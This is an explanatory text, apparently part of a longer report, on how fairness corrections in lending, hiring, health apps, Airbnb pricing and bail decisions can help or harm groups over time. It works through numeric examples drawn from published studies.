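| Chance of repaying | People | Expected change per borrower | Bank's profit per loan, 4-to-1 | Bank's profit per loan, 10-to-1 | Share of group with loans so far | Average change across the group |
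|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | +63.75 | +0.75 | +0.45 | 10% | +6.4 |
| 85% | 100 | +41.25 | +0.25 | −0.65 | 20% | +10.5 |
| 75% | 100 | +18.75 | −0.25 | −1.75 | 30% | +12.4 |
| 60% | 200 | −15 | −1 | −3.4 | 50% | +9.4 |
| 40% | 200 | −60 | −2 | −5.6 | 70% | −2.6 |
| 20% | 300 | −105 | −3 | −7.8 | 100% | −34.1 |

The last two columns trace what Liu and colleagues call the outcome curve, which plots the group's average score change against the share of the group that gets loans. Here the curve peaks at 30% and crosses zero at about 66%, the harm threshold beyond which lending causes active harm.

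The slope of the curve at any point is the expected change for the next borrower. Each new borrower is no more likely to repay than the one before, so the slope never increases and the curve is concave. Extra lending therefore helps the group up to the peak and then does more and more damage, and if the curve falls below zero, it cannot recover.

Relative harm starts earlier, at a lending rate that depends on the bank. With a 4-to-1 loss ratio, an unconstrained bank lends to 20% of the group, which gains 10.5 points on average. A correction that raises lending to between 20% and 42.5% increases that gain. This range is wider for a more cautious bank. With a 10-to-1 ratio, the unconstrained bank lends to only 10% of the group, and any rate between 10% and 55% is an improvement.

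Individual outcomes can differ widely from the average. If the 4-to-1 bank expands lending from 20% to 70% of the group, it adds 500 borrowers. Of these, 275 repay and gain 75 points each, while 225 default and lose 150 each. The group's average falls below zero even though most of the new borrowers are better off.

### How equal approval rates overshoot

In the other group, suppose half the members have a 95% chance of repaying, a fifth have an 85% chance and the rest have a 75% chance. The 4-to-1 bank lends to 70% of them. If demographic parity requires equal approval rates, the bank raises the common rate for as long as this sum is positive:

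disadvantaged group's share of applicants × profit on its next loan + other group's share × profit on its next loan

Suppose the disadvantaged group makes up 10% of applicants. As the common approval rate rises from 50% to 70%, the average profit per additional loan is 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 0.25 = +0.025, so the bank keeps lending. It accepts a loss of 2 on each new loan to the small group because it earns 0.25 on each new loan to the large group, which receives nine times as many. If the groups were the same size, the average would turn negative at a common approval rate of 30%.

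| Disadvantaged group's share of applicants | Common rate, 4-to-1 bank | Group's average change | Common rate, 10-to-1 bank | Group's average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | +12.4 | 10% | +6.4 |
| 20% | 50% | +9.4 | 30% | +12.4 |
| 10% | 70% | −2.6 | 50% | +9.4 |
| No correction | 20% | +10.5 | 10% | +6.4 |

With the 4-to-1 bank, the same correction helps the disadvantaged group when it is half of applicants, causes relative harm when it is a fifth, and causes active harm when it is a tenth. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if the bank's preferred approval rate for the other group is above the disadvantaged group's harm threshold, demographic parity causes active harm whenever the disadvantaged group is small enough.

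The 10-to-1 bank cannot do this damage here. It wants to lend to only half of the larger group, so the common rate never goes above 50%, which is below the harm threshold. But when the groups are the same size, the bank meets the requirement by cutting the advantaged group's approval rate from 50% to 10%, and nobody in the disadvantaged group gains a loan.

### When equal opportunity reduces lending

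Equal opportunity often does less harm than demographic parity, because it ties the number of loans to the number of people who would repay. Liu and colleagues compare the two when the groups' score distributions have the same shape but one group's scores are lower. If lending to everyone in the disadvantaged group who scores above that group's average would still benefit the group, then for some group sizes demographic parity causes active harm while equal opportunity improves the group's scores. In this setting, equal opportunity also improves scores whenever demographic parity does.

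Equal opportunity can also reduce loans to the disadvantaged group, as in the earlier example from Ben-Porat and colleagues. Demographic parity never does this if the unconstrained bank approves a smaller share of the disadvantaged group than of the other group. Suppose 300 of the disadvantaged group's 1,000 members have a 95% chance of repaying and 700 have a 10% chance. In the other group, 500 have a 95% chance and 500 have a 70% chance. The 4-to-1 bank lends only to people with a 95% chance, so it approves 30% of the disadvantaged group and 50% of the other. But equal opportunity equalizes the share of repayers who get loans, and that share is already higher in the disadvantaged group, at 80% compared with 58%.

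The bank can equalise these rates most cheaply by cutting the disadvantaged group's loans from 300 to about 215. This lowers the group's average gain from 19.1 points to 13.7, which is relative harm. Liu and colleagues attribute this to high inequality within the disadvantaged group, where a few members have excellent scores and most have poor ones. They also found cases where equal opportunity causes harm and demographic parity causes improvement, so neither requirement is safer in general.

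### The credit-score simulation

To see which of these outcomes real scores would produce, Liu and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, ranging from 300 to 850. They used the records to estimate the chance of repaying at each score, separately for Black and white borrowers. They set the Black share of the population at 18% and kept the score changes of +75 and −150 points.

| Rule | Black borrowers, 4-to-1 bank | Black borrowers, 10-to-1 bank |
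|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | No active harm | No active harm |
| Equal opportunity | No active harm | No active harm |
| Demographic parity | Active harm | No active harm |

When the bank's loss on a default was four times its profit on a repaid loan, equal opportunity and maximum profit gave Black borrowers similar average score changes, but demographic parity led the bank to lend past the harm threshold.

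The simulation uses real credit scores but hypothetical loans. In the records, a defaulter is anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months, so the default rates may not match borrowers' chances of repaying one additional loan. The simulation is good evidence that the gap between the two groups' scores was wide enough for demographic parity to overshoot, but weaker evidence of how many points any borrower would have lost.

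### Testing corrections by what happens to borrowers

Liu and colleagues calculated ideal thresholds, but developers usually apply a ready-made correction to a trained model. In 2022, Jorgensen, Black and colleagues tested such corrections in *Supposedly Fair Classification Systems and Their Impacts*. They generated 100,000 borrowers from the same credit data, 12% of them Black, and trained four types of model. They applied five fairness requirements to each model, using two methods from the Fairlearn toolkit. These are the average score changes for a decision tree with the method that closed gaps more fully.

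| Requirement | Black borrowers | White borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| None | +6.26 | +39.28 |
| Equal selection rates (demographic parity) | −38.36 | +39.52 |
| Equal true positive rates (equal opportunity) | −14.11 | +39.64 |
| Equal false positive rates | −4.46 | +39.52 |
| Equal true and false positive rates | −4.17 | +38.22 |
| Equal overall error rates | +6.26 | +36.87 |

Four of the five corrections turned a small gain for Black borrowers into a loss. The fifth left their average unchanged and reduced white borrowers' gain, which looks like levelling down. In 27 of the 40 combinations of model, requirement and method, the Black group's average was lower than under the uncorrected model. It was the same in seven and higher in six.

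Four of the six improvements involved naive Bayes, a simple type of model. Its uncorrected version left Black borrowers' scores unchanged on average. In the later tests by Jorgensen and colleagues, this version had a gap in true positive rates of 96 percentage points, so it refused nearly every reliable Black borrower. According to the outcome curve, a correction is most likely to help in such a case, because the group starts far to the left of the peak.

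Equal opportunity caused active harm in these tests but not in Liu and colleagues' simulation, probably because the baselines differed. Liu and colleagues' bank lends only when the chance of repaying is above 80%. The models in these tests were trained for accuracy, which counts a default and refusing someone who would have repaid as equally bad, so in effect they approved people with a chance above 50%. Even before a correction expanded lending, they were approving people who could expect to lose points. A profit-seeking bank with a stricter threshold would have more room to expand lending safely.

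In 2023, Jorgensen and colleagues also varied the make-up of the data. When Black borrowers made up 88% of the training population instead of 12%, most corrected models were about as good for them as the uncorrected one, in line with the theory about group size. Training on more Black borrowers who repaid did not reliably help when the researchers tested the models on a realistic population. These models used only credit score and race, so a bank with better information might identify the safest additional borrowers and do less harm.

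### What the harm depends on

One objection is that refusal also does harm. In the basic model, refusal leaves a person's score unchanged, although Liu and colleagues note that a refused application can lower it slightly. The right comparison is then between a loan and a refusal. If refusal costs r points, a loan is the better outcome when

p > (150 − r)/225

In their experiments, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that a refusal lowers an applicant's credit score by 50 points. The chance of repayment at which a borrower breaks even then falls from 67% to 44%. In the earlier example, the correction that caused active harm, lending to 70% of the disadvantaged group, would now be the less harmful choice. It would lower the group's average score by 17.6 points, compared with 29.5 under the 4-to-1 bank's unconstrained rule. Fifty points is a large penalty, however, and Liu and colleagues describe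 the real effect of a refusal on a credit score as small compared with that of a default. The stronger reason to count refusals is that they can cause losses a credit score does not record, such as having to borrow from a more expensive lender.

In other fields, a refusal can do more harm than a favourable decision. Valdrighi and colleagues give the example of an illness that gets worse if untreated and a treatment that does no harm if it fails. Offering that treatment to more people cannot make them sicker, so the fourth premise is much safer to assume there than in lending.

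A bank may also underestimate how likely members of the disadvantaged group are to repay. Liu and colleagues prove that it then lends too little to that group, both without a correction and under demographic parity. Under a further condition, the same is true of equal opportunity. Suppose the 200 people in the example to whom the bank assigns a 60% chance of repaying really have a 75% chance. Lending to half of the group would then raise its average by 16.1 points instead of 9.4, and would be better than lending to 30%. Before relying on this argument, a bank would need evidence that members of the group repay more often than their scores predict.

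The changes of +75 and −150 points are assumptions. The table applies them to the invented group of 1,000, along with two alternatives that Jorgensen and colleagues tested.

| Repayment | Default | Borrower's break-even chance | Lending rate that is best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| +75 | −150 | 67% | 30% |
| +100 | −100 | 50% | 50% |
| +150 | −75 | 33% | 70% |

The rate that caused active harm under the first assumption is the best possible rate under the third. In Jorgensen and colleagues' tests, demographic parity gave Black borrowers the worst result under all three assumptions. A credit score is also only a rough measure of welfare. A borrower may default on a car loan but keep a job because of the car, or repay on time by skipping meals.

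The model also covers only one round of lending. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) reviews later economic models in which loan demand and the pool of applicants change over time.

### When a fairer rule also benefits the lender

Liu and colleagues ask when a correction hurts borrowers. Valdrighi and colleagues use an adapted version of the same model to ask when too little fairness also hurts the lender. Their lender weights unfairness by λ, between 0 and 1, and its own loss by 1 − λ.

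A higher λ never reduces the lender's loss on today's applicants. But lending changes the scores that applicants have when they return. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on models whose use changes the population they make predictions about. Valdrighi and colleagues call a rule dominated if a fairer rule would be at least as good both for the lender and on the fairness measure, and better on at least one of the two, after counting both rules' effects on later applicants.

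Suppose an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, so the 4-to-1 bank expects to break even. If repayment would raise that chance to 90%, the bank can expect to earn 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.5 on the next loan. There is an 80% chance of reaching that point, so the first loan is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in later profit. If the applicant defaults, the bank refuses the next application and loses nothing more. If the bank refuses the first application, the applicant returns with at most an 80% chance and is worth nothing to it. In general, for a lender that cares only about profits and losses on its loans, the later gain from approving someone at the break-even point is

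cost of a default × (chance of repaying after the score rises − break-even chance)

Here the gain is 4 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.4. Because this is positive, the bank gets a more profitable pool of applicants if it also approves some people slightly below its break-even point.

Such a gain is always a reason for some correction when the aim is to help the worst-off group without reducing anyone's approvals. A correction meant to close the gap can also make the lender lose business in the advantaged group.

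Valdrighi and colleagues tested both aims on the 2003 credit data with a lender that loses 5 for every 1 it earns. With the first aim, the lowest non-dominated λ depended on how much repayment raised a score.

| Points gained by repaying | Lowest λ not dominated | Threshold for Black applicants at that λ |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

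Without a correction, the threshold for Black applicants was about 655. The threshold for white applicants did not change. When the aim was to close the gap, with repayment worth 75 points, the white threshold rose from about 600 to 700 as λ approached 0.4. White applicants were 88% of the population, so the lender's losses on them outweighed its gains on Black applicants. The lender did best with no correction.

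These comparisons count the lender's results on the later population but not its losses on the first round of loans. For a tiny change in the threshold, those losses hardly matter, because loans to applicants at the break-even point lose nothing on average. A drop from 655 to 580 is much larger, and the first-round losses could cancel some or all of the later gain. The results therefore support a modest correction more strongly than they support the particular thresholds in the table.

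### When the lender's gain hides the borrowers' loss

A modest correction can benefit both sides because some applicants the lender would refuse can still expect to gain points from a loan. For the 5-to-1 lender, these applicants have a 67% to 83% chance of repaying, and lending to them can also improve the lender's later results. Borrowers whose chance of repaying is below 67% can expect to lose points, but the lender may still benefit if those who repay become profitable enough.

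The conflict is sharper when the lender measures success by accuracy. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which default lowered a borrower's score by 150 points, while repayment and refusal left it unchanged. Suppose the lender counts every wrong decision as one error and refuses someone with a 50% chance of repaying. The expected error is 0.5, and it stays 0.5 when the person returns. If the lender approves the person instead, they default half of the time, and their chance of repaying a later loan might then drop to 20%. Refusing them next time would carry an expected error of only 0.2, compared with 0.5 if they had repaid. The average expected error in the next round therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.35, entirely because refusing the borrowers who defaulted is now less likely to be a mistake.

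In the simulation, the lender's accuracy improved with small increases in λ as Black applicants became less likely to repay. A lender that measured its performance by profits and losses on its loans saw no such improvement. Both lenders used the same thresholds and ended up with the same borrowers, so the apparent benefit came only from measuring performance by accuracy.

The fairness measure can mislead in a similar way. A measure based on equal opportunity counts only the refused people who would have repaid. If refusal damages people's prospects more than default does, a stricter lender can make refused applicants so much less likely to repay that fewer count as wrongly refused. The measure would improve because the lender had harmed them. A count of all refusals avoids this flaw, but it treats a loan that ends in default as a success.

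### Aiming for the outcome directly

A bank that wants to improve the disadvantaged group's position can aim for that directly instead of using approval rates as a stand-in. Liu and colleagues propose maximising the group's average score change while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. The solution is a threshold that sets the group's approval rate at the lower of two values: the rate that maximises the average score change and the highest rate that keeps the lost profit within the limit.

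In the first example, the 4-to-1 bank earns 100 from its 200 loans to the disadvantaged group. To bring the group's average gain to its peak, the bank must also lend to the 100 people with a 75% chance of repaying, at an expected loss of 0.25 each, or 25 in total. If it accepts that loss, the average gain rises from 10.5 points to 12.4. With a budget of 10, the bank can lend to 40 of them, and the average gain rises to about 11.3. The bank never lends to anyone who can expect to lose points, and it has no reason to refuse people in the other group.

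This approach leaves much of the approval gap, since 30% of the disadvantaged group and 70% of the other get loans. Someone who considers equal access important in itself would not accept that. The approach also needs a separate threshold for each group, which US credit law generally forbids.

The greatest difficulty is predicting how a loan will affect the borrower. If repayment added 150 points and default subtracted only 75, the best policy for the same group would be to make 700 loans instead of 300, provided the bank was willing to pay for them. A bank that confused the two cases would either refuse 400 people whom a loan would have helped on average or lend to 400 whom it would have harmed.

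## How applicants respond to a changed rule

The fifth premise behind fairness corrections is that applicants and officials will keep behaving as before. A changed rule can make applicants leave, game the score, or put more or less effort into qualifying. They may also decline to use a tool that would help them. Research on the first three responses consists mostly of simulations and theorems about simplified populations. A study of Airbnb hosts provides field data on the fourth.

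### Leaving

People can stop using a service that treats them badly. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, track each group's size with the equation

users next round = users now × retention rate + new arrivals

The retention rate depends on how the rule treats the group. Users of a speech-recognition or medical tool may leave when it makes too many errors, and loan applicants may leave when the bank refuses them.

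Suppose a health app tells users whether to see a doctor, which 60% of group A and 40% of group B need to do. The app misadvises 10% of a group when it refers the right share of that group, and more when it refers too many or too few:

error rate = 10% + 2.5 × (share referred − right share)²

The designers then impose demographic parity, so the app must refer the same share of each group. To minimise total errors, it sets that share to the average of 60% and 40%, weighted by group size. All users stay if their group's error rate is 10%, and each extra percentage point of errors drives away 8% of the group. Each round, 600 new users arrive from group A and 400 from group B.

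| Round | Users in A | Users in B | B's share of users | Referred in each group | Error rate, A | Error rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 40.0% | 52.0% | 11.6% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 1,123 | 685 | 37.9% | 52.4% | 11.4% | 13.9% |
| 3 | 1,594 | 873 | 35.4% | 52.9% | 11.3% | 14.2% |

After the first round, 87% of group A's users stay, but only 71% of group B's do. Group A's larger share then moves the referral rate closer to what suits group A, which raises group B's error rate and causes more of its users to leave. By round 10, group B makes up 14% of users, and its share keeps falling towards zero. The app satisfies demographic parity in every round. Without the correction, it would refer 60% of group A and 40% of group B, both groups would have a 10% error rate, and group B would remain 40% of users.

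Zhang and colleagues prove that when a group's growth makes the rule better for that group and worse for the other, one group's share of applicants can start to fall and then keeps falling. When errors drive people away, demographic parity, equal opportunity and a single threshold for everyone can all have this effect. In some of their simulations, one group became a small minority even though more of its members arrived in each round.

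A group's share of users need not fall to zero. If its retention rate stabilizes, its size approaches its arrivals per round divided by (1 − retention rate). A group that keeps 90% of its users each round therefore ends up ten times as large as its arrivals per round, and one that keeps 50% ends up twice as large.

Zhang and colleagues recommend equalising whatever makes people leave. If people leave because of errors, equal error rates keep the groups' sizes in proportion to their arrivals. However, a designer could equalise the rates by making more errors in the better-served group, which would reduce the total number of users. The designer also has to know why people leave. The researchers assumed a reason, even in a simulation that used real census records.

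The same loop can occur in software that recommends films or products. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) explain in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that users who get less relevant recommendations engage less, which can leave the software with less data about them. They argue that requiring fairness at each step may fail because the loop keeps recreating the gap, and they suggest planning for fairness over a longer period.

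### Gaming the score

Applicants game a score when they change what it records without becoming better qualified, for example by misreporting their income. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2021) shows how such gaming can make a corrected rule less fair than the ordinary one.

| Threshold | Group A selected | Group B selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
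| 70 | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| 60 | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| 50 | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

The designers raise the ordinary threshold from 70 to 80, which cuts the gap between the groups from 25 points to 15. If everyone can inflate their score by up to 20, a threshold of 80 admits everyone whose true score is at least 60, and a threshold of 70 admits everyone whose true score is at least 50. The corrected rule then has a gap of 30 points, compared with 20 under the ordinary rule, and selects 30% of group B instead of 50%.

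The higher threshold narrows the gap by excluding people who score in the 70s, most of whom belong to group A. But these people are closest to the new threshold, so they need the least gaming to get back in. If people could add only 10 points to their scores, the corrected rule would still have the smaller gap, at 25 points compared with 30 under the original rule.

Estornell and colleagues study rules that use one score and cannot use group membership. Assuming that gaming costs the same in both groups and that the gap between groups has a single peak as the threshold rises, they prove that the corrected rule is less fair than the ordinary one over some range of gaming ability if and only if it has the higher threshold. This holds for gaps in selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates. Training tends to produce a higher threshold when the advantaged group is overrepresented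 just above the ordinary rule's threshold.

An organisation might not notice the problem, because a stricter rule is harder to game. Estornell and colleagues show that, with enough gaming, the corrected rule can become more accurate than the ordinary rule while becoming less fair.

The proofs show that reversals can occur in models with several inputs, but not how often, so the researchers trained models on real records and simulated the gaming. Reversals were common in data on law students and on crime in different communities. They were uncommon in data on reoffending when the models used all the inputs, partly because the most predictive inputs were less closely related to race.

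### When gaming costs one group more

In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) consider two groups, one of which can raise its scores more easily than the other. For example, richer students can more easily afford courses that raise their test scores without preparing them better for college. If a college must use one threshold for everyone, then at the best threshold it can make only two kinds of error: admitting some unqualified students from the group that can raise its scores more easily, and rejecting some qualified students from the other group.

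Helping a disadvantaged group pay for test preparation can leave both groups worse off. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, rescaled here to a test marked out of 100, students in group A are qualified if they would score at least 40 unaided. The test understates ability in group B, so the threshold for those students is 30. The college considers admitting an unqualified student as bad as rejecting a qualified one.

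| | No subsidy | College pays 44% of group B's costs |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold the college chooses | 39.8 | 54.6 |
| Unqualified students admitted from A | Those with unaided scores of 27 to 40 | None |
| Qualified students rejected from B | None | Those with unaided scores of 30 to 35 |

The subsidy lets the college raise its threshold without losing too many qualified students from group B. But some of them still lose their places, and others must spend more to keep theirs. A student in group B with an unaided score of 35 previously spent 47% of what a place was worth to them on preparation. With the subsidy, the student spends 99%, because the higher threshold adds more to the cost than the subsidy removes. The college is better off, but no applicant in either group is.

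Hu and colleagues prove only that a subsidy can cause harm, not how often it does. A college can avoid the harm by keeping its old threshold when it introduces the subsidy. Changing the decision-maker's own goals may also help. In one example from *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024), this reduced both gaming and unfairness and left the decision-maker only slightly worse off.

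### The incentive to qualify

Applicants can also respond by acquiring skills, and a hiring or promotion requirement can give them more or less reason to do so. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) studies employers who must decide whom to promote without knowing exactly who is qualified. Suppose employers use a test with three possible results.

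| Test result | Qualified workers | Unqualified workers |
|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 0% |
| Middle | 60% | 30% |
| Low | 0% | 70% |

A promotion is worth $10,000 to a worker. In each group, 10% of workers can qualify at a cost of $2,000, another 10% at $3,800 and 40% at $5,000. The rest would have to spend more than $10,000. An employer promotes anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified.

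Employers believe that 60% of group A is qualified. A group A worker with a middle result then has a 75% chance of being qualified, so employers promote everyone with a middle or high result. Qualifying raises a worker's chance of promotion from 30% to 100%, which is worth $7,000. The 60% who can qualify for $5,000 or less do so, which confirms the employers' belief.

Employers believe that 20% of group B are qualified. A middle result then means only a one-in-three chance of being qualified, so they promote only workers with high results. Qualifying raises the chance of promotion from zero to 40%, which is worth $4,000. Only 20% find that worthwhile, so the employers' belief is again correct because they acted on it. The two groups have the same abilities and costs, but employers promote 72% of group A and 8% of group B.

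Now the government requires equal promotion rates. Group B is a tenth of the workforce, so employers keep promoting 72% of group A and raise group B's rate to match. Only 44% of group B has a high or middle result, so employers must also promote half of the group B workers with low results. An unqualified worker in group B now has a 65% chance of promotion. Qualifying is therefore worth only $3,500, and the workers for whom it costs $3,800 stop doing it. The qualified share of group B falls from 20% to 10% and stays there, even though the promotion gap has closed.

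The same requirement could have removed the stereotype. If employers had expected 60% of group B to qualify, they would have treated both groups alike, and 60% of group B would have qualified.

In this example, a milder requirement would break the stereotype even if employers started with a low opinion of group B. If they had to promote at least 44% of the group, they could promote everyone with a middle or high result and nobody with a low one. Qualifying would be worth $7,000, so 60% of group B would qualify. Employers would then choose to promote 72% of the group, and the government could drop the requirement. Lowering a standard strengthens the incentive to qualify if the old standard excluded many qualified workers, but weakens it if the new standard accepts most unqualified ones.

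Coate and Loury prove that a requirement for equal rates removes the stereotype under some conditions, but under others can leave it in place or make it worse. If qualifying costs one group more from the start, the requirement can also widen the skill gap between the groups. They argue that rewarding workers directly for advancing is more reliable. In the example, a $3,000 bonus for promoted workers in group B would make qualifying worth $5,200 under the old strict standard, and 60% of the group would then qualify.

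In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) created statistical discrimination among participants playing firms and workers. They then paid the firms subsidies for hiring workers from the disfavoured group. Subsidies of different sizes and durations had nearly the same effect and practically eliminated discrimination. Coate and Loury were most concerned with a separate question, whether such gains last after the policy ends.

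### What acceptance does to later qualifications

People's qualifications can also change after a decision. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two effects. A "leg-up" effect makes accepted people more likely to be qualified later, for example because they gain experience. A "lack of motivation" effect makes them less likely to be qualified, because they have less reason to try.

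Suppose a company accepts 30% of the disadvantaged group and 70% of the other group, and a correction changes both rates to 50%. The table shows what happens after one round, assuming for simplicity that a person's later qualifications depend only on their group and on whether the company accepted them.

| Effect of acceptance | Chance of being qualified later, disadvantaged group | Chance of being qualified later, other group | Later gap, old rule | Later gap, corrected rule |
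|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | 50% if accepted, 30% if rejected | 80% if accepted, 60% if rejected | 38 points | 30 points |
| Lack of motivation | 30% if accepted, 50% if rejected | 60% if accepted, 80% if rejected | 22 points | 30 points |

Zhang and colleagues prove a similar long-run result for groups in which equally qualified people have the same range of scores but respond differently to decisions. Demographic parity and equal opportunity never widen the gap in qualifications if the leg-up effect dominates, and never narrow it if lack of motivation dominates. The disadvantaged group does not overtake the other in either case.

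The results change if scores differ between groups. Suppose the leg-up effect dominates and both groups respond alike, but unqualified people in one group tend to score lower than those in the other. Under some further conditions, equal opportunity then narrows the long-run gap, while demographic parity may narrow it or produce a direction flip. If the groups would have become equally qualified without a correction, either requirement can create a gap.

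Simulations based on US credit scores and a leg-up effect ranked the fairness rules differently. Demographic parity generally led to more equal repayment rates than equal opportunity, which sometimes widened the gap. The credit scores were real, but the researchers chose how people responded to decisions, so an organisation needs evidence on how acceptance affects its own applicants. It can also support people directly, whether it accepts or rejects them. In the model, anything that makes people more likely to become or remain qualified raises their group's long-run qualification rate.

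### Gaps that appear or fade over many rounds

Gaps can arise even if two groups start out identical and a college always admits the best applicants. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) studies a college that gives priority to highly able applicants and treats both groups alike. Suppose each group has 100 members, and by chance 55 are highly able in the first group and 45 in the second. The college has 60 places, so it admits 33 applicants from the first group and 27 from the second. In the next generation, 80% of those who replace graduates are highly able, compared with 30% of those who replace everyone else. The expected numbers of highly able members are then 46.5 and 43.5, so the gap shrinks from 10 to 3.

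The gap lasts longer if college matters more. With chances of 90% and 10% instead of 80% and 30%, it would shrink only to 4.8. Pokharel and colleagues prove that such gaps disappear on average in the long run, but random variation keeps creating new ones, especially in small populations. Equal admission rates in one year therefore do not guarantee equality later.

A small advantage for the leading group, such as better contacts, can make a gap permanent. In the first version of the example, adding 2 percentage points to each leading-group member's chance of being highly able would hold the gap at about 3 people. The gap would persist even though the groups started out the same and the college applied the same rule to both.

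*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* shows how gaps can persist without a correction. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) examines what it costs to remove a gap. Jabbari and Wang study a lender that must keep the difference between two groups' average credit scores within a limit. They define the price of fairness as the share of profit the lender gives up. If the lender would earn $100 without the limit and $20 with it, the price is 80%.

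When the lender has only one round to meet the limit, the price can be close to 100%, even if the groups' scores are almost identical at the start. With many rounds, the lender can invest in applicants who are not yet profitable but whose scores should rise if they get a loan. In the one-step lending model, these applicants had between a two-thirds and an 80% chance of repaying. Jabbari and Wang prove that simple policies of this kind can remove long-run gaps at a low price, and tests on synthetic data and US credit scores support the result. The lender must be able to wait for its return and to treat the groups differently, but US credit law generally forbids such different treatment.

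Chouldechova identified a conflict between fairness measures when base rates differ. If people respond to incentives, a decision-maker can also avoid this conflict. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) proposes first equalising the groups' error rates, then adjusting the rewards or penalties until both groups behave alike.

Suppose an agency flags 80% of people who break a rule and 20% of people who comply, and fines everyone it flags. Complying lowers a person's chance of a fine by 60 percentage points, so a $1,000 fine makes it worth spending up to $600 to comply. In group A, 70% can comply for $600 or less. In group B, where complying costs more, it takes up to $900 for 70% to comply. If the agency fines group A $1,000 and group B $1,500, then 70% of each group complies. The two groups then have the same false positive rate, true positive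 rate and false discovery rate.

But people in group B pay $500 more for the same decision, although complying was already harder for them. A larger reward for complying would have the same effect on behaviour without that injustice, but would cost the agency money. Penn and Patty accept that identical decisions may have to carry different consequences, and compare this with income-based fines. They also show that in many circumstances an agency can satisfy the statistical measures without treating the groups differently in this way.

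### Unequal uptake of Airbnb's pricing tool

An optional correction helps only the people who use it. Airbnb offers hosts a free tool called Smart Pricing, which uses an algorithm to set their nightly prices. It may lower a host's nightly price but increase their total income by attracting more bookings. According to a company manager interviewed by Tech Brew (2021), Airbnb created the tool partly to reduce the earnings gap between white and Black hosts.

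In *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?*, Zhang, Mehta and colleagues (2021) treated hosts' voluntary adoption of the tool as a natural experiment. Before the tool was introduced, white hosts earned $12.16 more per day than Black hosts, according to INFORMS's *New Research Finds Algorithm Meant to Eliminate Racial Disparities in Airbnb Revenue* (2021). The Rotman School of Management reports that Black hosts who adopted the tool gained $13.92 a day, while white hosts who adopted it gained $5.22. This $8.70 difference closed about 71% of the gap.

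Black hosts were 41% less likely to adopt the tool. The overall gap grew by 20% between July 2015 and August 2017, which the researchers attribute to low uptake among Black hosts.

The published averages do not fully explain the increase. Suppose 40% of white hosts adopted the tool, and therefore about 24% of Black hosts. Averaged over all hosts in each group, including those who didn't adopt it, the gain would be $2.09 for white hosts and $3.29 for Black hosts, so the gap would shrink by $1.20. Black hosts would have to be at least 62% less likely to adopt for the difference in adoption alone to widen the gap, so something else must have contributed. Hosts with the tool may have taken bookings from hosts without it, which would have hurt Black hosts more because fewer of them used it, or earnings may already have been diverging for other reasons.

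The study uses real earnings, so it is better evidence of how people respond than the models are. But Airbnb did not assign the tool at random, and hosts who chose it may have differed from those who did not. The finding that Black adopters gained more is also better supported than the explanation for the wider overall gap.

Nobody has established why fewer Black hosts used the tool. According to a co-author's account for the Rotman School of Management, hosts find it hard to judge whether the tool would help because they cannot see how the algorithm works. The tool also suited Black hosts less well. Guests' demand for their homes was lower, but the tool ignored race. Zhang and colleagues found that its prices were further from the best ones for Black hosts than for white hosts. They suggest using race in the algorithm, but INFORMS reports that US policy does not permit this.

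Airbnb could instead encourage more Black hosts to adopt the tool. The researchers recommend starting with those of lower socioeconomic status, because they suspect hosts with advanced degrees are already better at setting prices. Airbnb told Tech Brew that the number of active US listings using the tool had grown by more than 50% in three years. That figure covers hosts of all races, so it does not show whether the racial gap in adoption has narrowed.

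## How officials and employers respond to a changed rule

The fifth premise behind fairness corrections, that people go on behaving as before, also applies to the people who use a rule. But judges and caseworkers can overrule a corrected score, employers can guess at information that a correction hides, and firms can weaken a correction at a later stage.

### From score to decision

A model usually produces a prediction, which a person then turns into a decision. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes this process for bail in Kentucky. From March 2011, a defendant's risk score was the sum of points for 12 yes-or-no questions, including 7 points for already having a case pending. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges saw the risk level but not the exact score. In June 2011, a new state law added a recommendation that judges set no money bail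 for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who could then leave jail without paying. The judge still made the final decision.

A correction to the score therefore helps a group only as far as officials act on it. If judges can be lenient with or without a recommendation, then

share treated leniently = s × f + (1 − s) × d

where s is the share of the group that the rule recommends for leniency, f is how often officials follow that recommendation, and d is how often they are lenient without one. In this invented example, d is 20% for both groups, and a correction raises s for group B from 60% to 80%, the same as for group A.

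| | Group A treated leniently | Group B treated leniently | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction (officials follow 70% of recommendations for A, 50% for B) | 60% | 38% | 22 points |
| After it, officials behave as before | 60% | 44% | 16 points |
| After it, officials follow only 35% for B | 60% | 32% | 28 points |

The recommendations are equal in both of the last two rows. But if officials distrust the new recommendations and follow fewer than 42.5% of those for group B, the group ends up worse off than before the correction.

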